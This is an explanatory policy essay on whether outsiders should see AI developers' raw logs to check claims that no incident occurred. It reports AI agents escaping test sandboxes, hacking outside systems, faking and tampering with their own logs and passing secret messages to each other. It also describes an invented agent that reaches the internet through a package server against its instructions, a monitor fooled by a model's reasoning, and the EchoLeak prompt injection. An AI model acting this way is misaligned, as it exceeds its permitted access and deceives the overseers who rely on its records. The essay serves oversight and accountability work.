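# Outside access to raw logs for checking AI developers' claims that nothing went wrong

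## What developers claim did not happen, and what their logs record

Some of the statements that companies publish about their large AI models are claims of absence, meaning claims that something did not happen or does not exist. For example, a developer may state that a review found no further incidents, that an intruder got no further than one contractor's system, or that a new model cannot yet carry out a certain kind of attack. Such claims drew close attention in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed break-ins of its own.

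When a developer claims that something did not happen, the evidence that could show the claim to be wrong is usually a raw log, the original machine record of what a model, user or system did, before anyone selects, summarises or redacts it. The developer usually holds the only copy.

There are exceptions. In September 2026 a group of outside researchers reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly dead German programming site. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had not told the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so they did not need OpenAI's records at all. That was luck, since the agents happened to pick a site that keeps every edit. Anthropic's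 break-ins went the other way. Its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and neither of the two that it managed to reach had noticed, as the company wrote in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Had Anthropic not gone back through its own transcripts, it is hard to see who would have found out. (A transcript is the record of one model run or conversation, including inputs, outputs and actions.)

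### Three kinds of claim

The simplest kind of claim is that no incident occurred. After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched a much larger set of transcripts, and in September 2026 it reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity". This is a claim about past events, and a single transcript that the search skipped or misread could refute it.

"No misuse detected" is a claim about what people did with a model. Earlier in 2026, a private online group used a contractor's system to get into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with only a few business partners. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or touched Anthropic's own systems. Finding no evidence is a weaker claim than saying that nothing happened, because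 a developer that had barely looked could truthfully make it. Even a thorough search covers only what passed through the developer's own product. In one threat report, OpenAI described a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the same user later asked it to edit suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it.

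"No dangerous capability" is a claim about what a model could do. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High level for cyberattack ability but not the Critical level. These levels come from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for responding to dangerous abilities as they emerge. It could no longer rule out Critical for its next model. Searching past events cannot settle a claim like this. The evidence comes from test runs, and a model that has the ability may still fail a test because it refused or because the testers set it up badly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call these false negatives in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Six days after releasing that next model, OpenAI acknowledged a related point about good behaviour, adding a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*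 (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Developers sometimes gather such claims into a risk report, a written argument about how much risk their models pose. Readers see the argument and some of the numbers, but rarely the logs of the runs they are based on.

### What a raw log contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what an investigator would want. It draws on aviation and other fields with long practice in accident investigation, and sorts the useful information into three groups: activity logs, documentation of (and access to) the system, and information about the tools an agent used. The activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of both the model and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools and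 filters what comes back. It recommends that developers store all of these inputs and outputs by default, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers and the model version.

Add the records that a security team keeps, and a fairly complete set looks like this:

| Record | What it contains | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the model took in, and its replies | Whether someone asked for the behaviour, or a hostile web page planted it |
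| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a model writes before acting | Whether the model had registered that a target was real or off limits |
| Tool calls | Each command, web request or purchase, and the tool's answer | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Network and infrastructure logs | Connections, log-ins and changes of permission on the surrounding machines | Where data went |
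| Classifier flags | The verdicts of automatic filters that score text or actions for danger | Whether an alarm went off |
| Review records | Who opened which alert or transcript, when, and what they decided | Who knew, and how early |

Developers often withhold a model's chain of thought from outsiders, and Ezell and colleagues note that it is usually missing from existing public databases of AI incidents, which depend on news stories and volunteers. Charnock and colleagues say that the chain of thought also helps evaluators of a model's capabilities distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real limit. But it is not necessarily an accurate account of what the model believed. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins mostly to a badly configured test, partly because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. By September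 Anthropic had reread the same transcripts, rerun the models from various points in them, and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. The company said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Infrastructure logs can reveal a problem before anyone has read a transcript. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff read the transcript of the agent's run only after noticing this, and found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real public software project.

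Ezell and colleagues' list omits review records, which is a gap. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents passing messages and getting onto the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about it. An investigator could establish from the transcripts that the behaviour occurred, but would need to know who had looked at them to establish that someone at the company had already seen it.

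### A true summary with a line missing

A summary can mislead by distorting only a little, as in this invented example. A developer asks an agent to speed up a company's sales report. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and may download approved software from one internal machine, the package server.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Prompt | Make the sales report load faster. Do not use the internet. |
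| 10:20 | Tool call | Runs the tests; 3 of 40 fail |
| 10:31 | Chain of thought | The package server can fetch outside pages. A fix may be online. |
| 10:32 | Tool call | Has the package server fetch a page from a public website; the page arrives |
| 10:40 | Tool call | Runs the tests; all 40 pass |
| 10:41 | Output | The report now loads in under a second. |

The summary reads, "The agent finished in 39 minutes and all 40 tests passed. It contacted no machine except the approved package server, and the firewall blocked nothing." All of this is true, but the agent also broke its instructions at 10:32 by using the package server to reach the internet. Someone who had only the firewall's records would see permitted traffic. Someone who had the tool calls but not the chain of thought would see the odd request, but might mistake it for a misdirected download. Whoever wrote the summary need not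 have lied, since they may have worked from the firewall report and never opened the transcript. The route is realistic, as OpenAI found that its agents had reached the internet through a package server in May 2026.

Ezell and colleagues analyze a similar real case, EchoLeak. This was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. To find out why, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and a record of what Microsoft changed.

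### Four things a claim of absence depends on

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included both successful and failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm. Under the OECD definition that Ezell and colleagues use, an AI incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is only a "hazard". A developer that adopted this definition could leave out most of those episodes and truthfully report very few incidents.

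The German wiki incident fell into such a gap. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI classed it as a kind of misalignment (a model failing to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* rightly notes that a wiki full of agents' notes is not clearly a case of either. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. They say it refused to answer, but even a frank "no" would have depended on how OpenAI interpreted "similar".

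Outsiders face the same difficulty in checking what developers say about agents' motives. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks done by coding agents and said that most of the incidents it flagged came from agents misreading instructions or being overzealous, not from agents deliberately acting against Google. That may well be right, but an outsider would have to read the flagged runs to check it.

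*Coverage* is the share of relevant activity that the developer recorded, kept and searched. It can fail at any of these steps. Anthropic's first search in July 2026, for instance, skipped a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Whether a log is kept depends on the retention period, which is how long the developer stores it before deleting it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they would normally store nothing. Anthropic's fourth break-in dates from January 2026 and came to light in August. Anthropic had kept those test transcripts, but a customer's session from January, on a 30-day schedule, would have been deleted months earlier. The longer period applies only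 to violations already detected, so the logs that could refute a claim of "no misuse detected" are deleted first.

*Recall* is the share of real incidents in the searched records that the search finds. If coverage is *c*, recall is *r*, and *n* incidents happened, each with the same independent chance *c* × *r* of being found, then the chance that the developer finds none of them is (1 − *cr*)ⁿ. With half of the activity covered and a recall of 80%, the developer would miss a single incident 60% of the time, but would miss all of five incidents only about 8% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence against a common problem, but only weak evidence against a rare one.

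The independence assumption is generous, because monitors that miss one incident tend to miss others with the same cause. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on its own cases, the ones that read chains of thought after the fact would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. The monitor, itself a model, accepted the reasoning it read, which was that nothing was real, and it might well have passed any other run with the same reasoning. Nor can anyone measure recall against incidents that nobody knows about. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve its monitor's recall, which helps with that type of behaviour but is little evidence that the monitor would catch the next type. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same worry in March about an Anthropic risk report, arguing that because the company's assessment had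 missed some minor misbehaviour, there might be more that nobody had detected.

Staff can alter or delete logs, and ordinary repairs can accidentally erase evidence. The models may also interfere with logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with them.

### Who might read the logs

The developer creates and stores the logs and decides who sees them, unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Outside evaluators get access by agreement with the developer. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, have the most access, close to that of an employee. Evaluators who see confidential material may publish a redaction statement, a note on whether the developer removed information that mattered to their conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,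 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed six days of work on OpenAI's premises, begins with a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

Public authorities are regulators, legislatures and courts. An affected person is anyone whose data, money or systems a model touched, including an organisation such as Hugging Face. Affected people who sue may get the logs through discovery, the stage when each side can be ordered to hand over evidence. If the logs no longer exist, the result may depend on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when evidence is missing or inconclusive. The public, including researchers and journalists, sees only what one of the other groups chooses to publish.

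There are roughly four views on who should see the logs. Some people would leave the logs with developers and rely on them to report incidents themselves, in the spirit of the "blameless postmortem" that Anthropic invoked in July, which aims to fix the fault rather than punish anyone. Others want vetted evaluators to read the logs in confidence. METR's list of what such evaluators need, as reported by The Decoder, includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. A third group distrusts any voluntary arrangement and wants public authorities to have the power to demand the logs. A fourth group thinks affected people, researchers and the public should see them too. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, came close to this position when he told Nolan that the Hugging Face case called for "dozens of properly independent people"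 with as much time and access as they needed.

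## The view that developers should keep the logs and report incidents themselves

Most existing rules on reporting AI incidents are based on this view. Under these rules, a developer that finds a serious enough incident reports it to the authorities, who read the developer's account but not the records behind it.

### The case for leaving it to developers

One argument for this view is that developers have the expertise to interpret the logs. SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most powerful ones), lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they did. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), who want government bodies to verify companies' claims, explain this choice in *Trust but Verify* by noting that the companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". An outsider who received a million agent transcripts would first have to learn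 which machines were off limits and which odd-looking commands were part of the test. The people who built the test already know this, and they can act on what they find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that its goal is "to respond to incidents in a rapid, coordinated way". It pointed to its ability to withdraw a model version worldwide, which it had used when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

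Logs are also full of other people's information, such as a customer's source code or medical questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes companies resisting outside access because of privacy and trade secrets. These worries have some basis. The paper notes that even ordinary access to a model can let someone extract training data or copy the model's abilities into another model. Logs that include the chain of thought would presumably make copying even easier.

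The argument about candour is harder to dismiss. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If every finding brings an investigation and press coverage, staff will search less or write less down. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it appeals to the blameless postmortem.

Events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face breach and let outside investigators in. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office then opened investigations, and the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. By contrast, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. Arnold and Llerena (2026),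 in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this pattern wherever reporting is voluntary, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. But they conclude from this that reporting should be compulsory for everyone, with minimum standards for the risk assessments behind it.

Scrutiny has not visibly stopped disclosure. In October, three months after its first break-ins became public, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because a practice copy of the form had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. However, nobody outside a company can count the searches it was too nervous to run. But the candour argument is about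 what happens to a company after it finds something, not who may read the logs. A government could promise lenient treatment to companies that report early and still ask for the logs.

The claims about knowledge and speed have held up less well. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so through a general public inbox. It has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

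### The reporting laws

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill's author then wrote SB 53 as a compromise, without the audits. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as SB 53 but set a shorter deadline for reporting.

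The EU's AI Act contains two sets of duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out what developers who sign it should do. The SB 53 column below follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Article 73 (EU AI Act) | Code of Practice (EU) |
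|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Four kinds of "critical safety incident"; three require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Essentially the same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms where a general-purpose model contributed, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
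| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority such as the police | New York State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office |
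| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary | No fixed list; an incomplete first report may precede the full one | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and root cause |
| Must the company attach logs? | No | No | No | No |
| Must it ever report that nothing happened? | No | No | No | No |
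| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts at the beginning of 2027 | Barely (see below) | Yes, for companies that signed |

Article 73 would probably not cover a laboratory test that went wrong, because a general-purpose model under test is not a high-risk system on the market. The AI Act set August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on to December 2027, so it has little to apply to for now. One of its provisions is stricter than anything in SB 53's reporting rules. Before informing the authorities, a company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

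Fischer and Presta find no US federal statute that clearly requires companies to report a breakout. After the visa incident, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked a senior Pentagon official to design a process for this. But the practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary.

No company has to report that it found nothing, so a regulator cannot learn much when a company files no report. Nothing may have happened, something may have happened below the reporting threshold, or the company may never have looked. The closest existing requirement is in SB 53, under which large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.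 That ban could cover a dishonest claim that nothing happened, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly a company must have looked.

There also seems to be no public count of reports filed under these schemes. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. The first annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, is due from January 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If California has received no reports, that could be because there were no reportable incidents or because developers failed to report them.

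OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later, as a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office did know of that incident and was in contact with the company. Lawyers disagree about whether the law required even the Hugging Face report. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition arguably did not cover the breach, since it caused none of the listed harms, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

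### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. To meet it, an event must fit one of four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
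2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
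4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so the first three categories don't apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each part of the fourth.

Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test, but might have been trying every available means without hiding anything. The evidence for deception is now much stronger. According to Mission Local's summary, METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

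SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads too much into the text when it reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably satisfies this part of the definition.

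The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. An agent that can break out of a network and hack a company unaided is more dangerous than one that cannot, but almost any improvement in a model increases what it can do. A breach with limited monetary loss is also far less severe than 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the law covers the breach, and that arguably it does not.

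So Snow's answer was defensible, but the text did not require it. Snow also gave that answer 16 days before METR published its findings on the faked logs. The state's emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

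The definition is also circular. To know whether it must report to the state, a developer has to know whether its agents were deceptive and how much the risk has risen, which an investigation is supposed to find out. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to produce that information and should not require it in advance. The company that holds the logs makes the judgement until someone outside investigates. If it decides not to file, it is implicitly claiming that no reportable incident occurred, and nobody else sees that claim.

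### How much hospitals miss

American hospitals have worked under a similar arrangement for much longer. To take part in Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over, a hospital must track harm to its patients and analyse the causes. In July 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of how well hospitals do this, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

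The study built on an earlier one, in which the inspector general's office randomly sampled 770 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018. Nurses and doctors working for the office searched the patients' medical records for harm caused by care. They estimated that a quarter of patients had suffered harm, ranging from temporary problems to death. For the 2025 report, the office asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured those events.

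The hospitals had failed to record half of the events that harmed patients. In many cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording such events was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and fewer still led to improvements.

This is only a rough guide to AI developers. A developer's machines can log everything automatically, and a monitor can read every transcript, whereas a hospital often depends on a busy nurse to fill in a form. On the other hand, an AI system might falsify its own logs, while patients rarely falsify their charts. If a developer's system had only a 50% chance of capturing each incident, independently of the others, a developer with three incidents would still have a one-in-eight chance of honestly reporting none.

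The study also weakens the argument about candour. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send safety reports to specialist organisations in confidence and largely keeps those reports out of court. Hospitals with this protection available still missed half of the harm, and the main reasons staff gave concerned what counts as harm, not fear of punishment. Protecting AI companies that report may be worthwhile, but legal protection did not lead hospitals to report events that staff never thought of as reportable.

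### Fixing the definitions without handing over the logs

Someone who favours self-reporting can accept all of this and reply that the definitions are at fault. If hospitals miss events because they define harm too narrowly, and SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach because it requires deaths or proof of catastrophic risk, then legislators should write broader definitions, which they can do without making companies give anyone their logs.

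Much of the current reform effort takes this view. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover the recent ones. The recommendations that followed in November, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are still proposals. They would expand incident reporting and also go well beyond self-reporting by requiring independent oversight. In early December, Newsom was planning an order to let agencies prepare for new AI rules before the legislature passes them, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. OpenAI itself has said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according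 to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report information that would change how the government or the public understands the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and security failures. They argue that a wide definition is reasonable where the report is short, and that lawmakers could save the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They also favour periodic reports. These would partly solve the problem of silence, because a company that had to file every quarter could not say nothing, and a regulator could ask it to state what it had searched and what it had found.

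*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes extending incident reporting to near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly.

These changes would help. A definition that covered loss of control without injury would have required reports on the Hugging Face breach and probably on Anthropic's break-ins, instead of leaving disclosure to the companies' goodwill. But even the best definition applies only to incidents that the developer has found and understood. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have started for the break-in that Anthropic's first search skipped. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment,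 and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to do a weak one or none.

It would also be hard to tell whether a better definition had worked. If reports to California rose from none to forty a year, those forty could be most of the incidents or a small fraction of them. The inspector general could put the hospitals' miss rate at half only because reviewers from outside the hospitals had read the patients' records. To get an equivalent figure for AI developers, someone outside the companies would have to read at least a sample of the raw logs. For this sort of reason, GovAI's brief adds to self-reporting by calling for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and for rules on which data developers must preserve.

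## The view that vetted evaluators should read the logs in confidence

A cautious way to give outsiders access to the logs is to choose a few people with the right skills, require them to keep the logs confidential, and let them publish their conclusions. The public never sees the logs, but it hears from someone who has read them and does not work for the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to work with evaluators in roughly this way.

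### What confidential access adds

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company developing the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument is still a good one.

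The argument for confidential access is especially strong when a developer claims that something never happened. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make, including that no model ever attempted to subvert the company's controls during internal use. That claim covers every run of every model inside the company, so someone who can only send prompts to the released product cannot check it.

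Evaluators with confidential access have already learned things that the public could not. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version of that risk report, which METR could also read. Its central estimate was slightly under a doubling, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. Earlier in the year METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report, which drew on a small survey of how staff used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was minor, but it is the same mistake as treating an unsearched log as clean, and someone who read only the summary would have been unlikely to notice it.

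Evaluators working inside a company can also test its monitoring. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's publications, describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. Another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A developer's report that no alarms went off is more believable if an expert has tried and failed to evade its monitoring, and less believable if the expert succeeded.

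### How much METR has seen

METR has worked under very different terms, sometimes within the same few months. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes that stay in detail.

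| | Review of a risk report | Frontier Risk Report | Assessment inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | "Relatively lightweight"; published 20 October 2026 | 16 February to 16 March 2026; published in May | 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff; published 5 November |
| Data | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with raw chains of thought; private information on how each company used and monitored AI | About 15 staff interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; the private risk report |
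| Payment | No fee disclosed | No fee disclosed | None, but Anthropic let METR use its models free |
| Who could redact? | Anthropic, any part of the review | Each company, any private information about itself | Anthropic, any private information |
| Who could veto? | Anthropic | Nobody, but a company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information | Nobody, under the terms that Anthropic announced in October |

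Anthropic's formal rights were a poor predictor of what got published. It could have blocked the October review altogether but removed nothing from it, while it removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen very little worth hiding. As evaluators get deeper access, more of what they learn is secret, so the right to redact matters more.

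Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, any company could also leave partway through, for any reason, without the public knowing. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked the draft and withdrew. METR acknowledges this, describing the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability". However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

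As METR describes them, none of these three projects involved searching a company's raw logs for incidents the company had missed. METR ran models, interviewed staff and studied internal figures. Its investigation of the Hugging Face breach involved reading the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI already knew about that incident. Employee-like access would make a search for unknown incidents possible, but the first results from it come from other kinds of work.

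### The terms that evaluators want

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigations after incidents. It sets out the questions that an outside investigation should answer, the access this might require and how investigators should share their findings. Investigators would be able to run the models involved as well as read transcripts. A transcript records what an agent did once, so investigators have to run the model again to learn how often it would do the same thing, or whether a small change in its instructions would have stopped it.

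In October METR published general terms for its work with companies. Under these terms, a company may redact private information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The redaction statements at the start of METR's recent reports come from these terms.

Anthropic announced its own arrangements a day later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes showing this material to evaluators instead, with the aim of closing the gap between their understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company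 equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

The terms on publication are better than any METR had before. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's assessments. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

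A scale for comparing such arrangements already exists. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, in which the auditors take a good deal of the company's information on trust.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information, so that they rely less on the company's statements, and has them examine the company as a whole.
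- AAL-3 requires longer and deeper access, and moves towards ruling out serious deception by the company.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. An evaluator who reviewed only a risk report would probably struggle to reach AAL-1. The assessment inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it covered one question about the company, not its safety as a whole.

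The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for checking a claim that nothing went wrong. At the lower levels, an evaluator can find an honest mistake, such as a set of transcripts that a search skipped. But a company that wanted to hide an incident could leave the relevant logs out of the folder it shared. To rule that out, evaluators would have to establish independently which logs ought to exist. As far as is publicly known, no company has let anyone do this.

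### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

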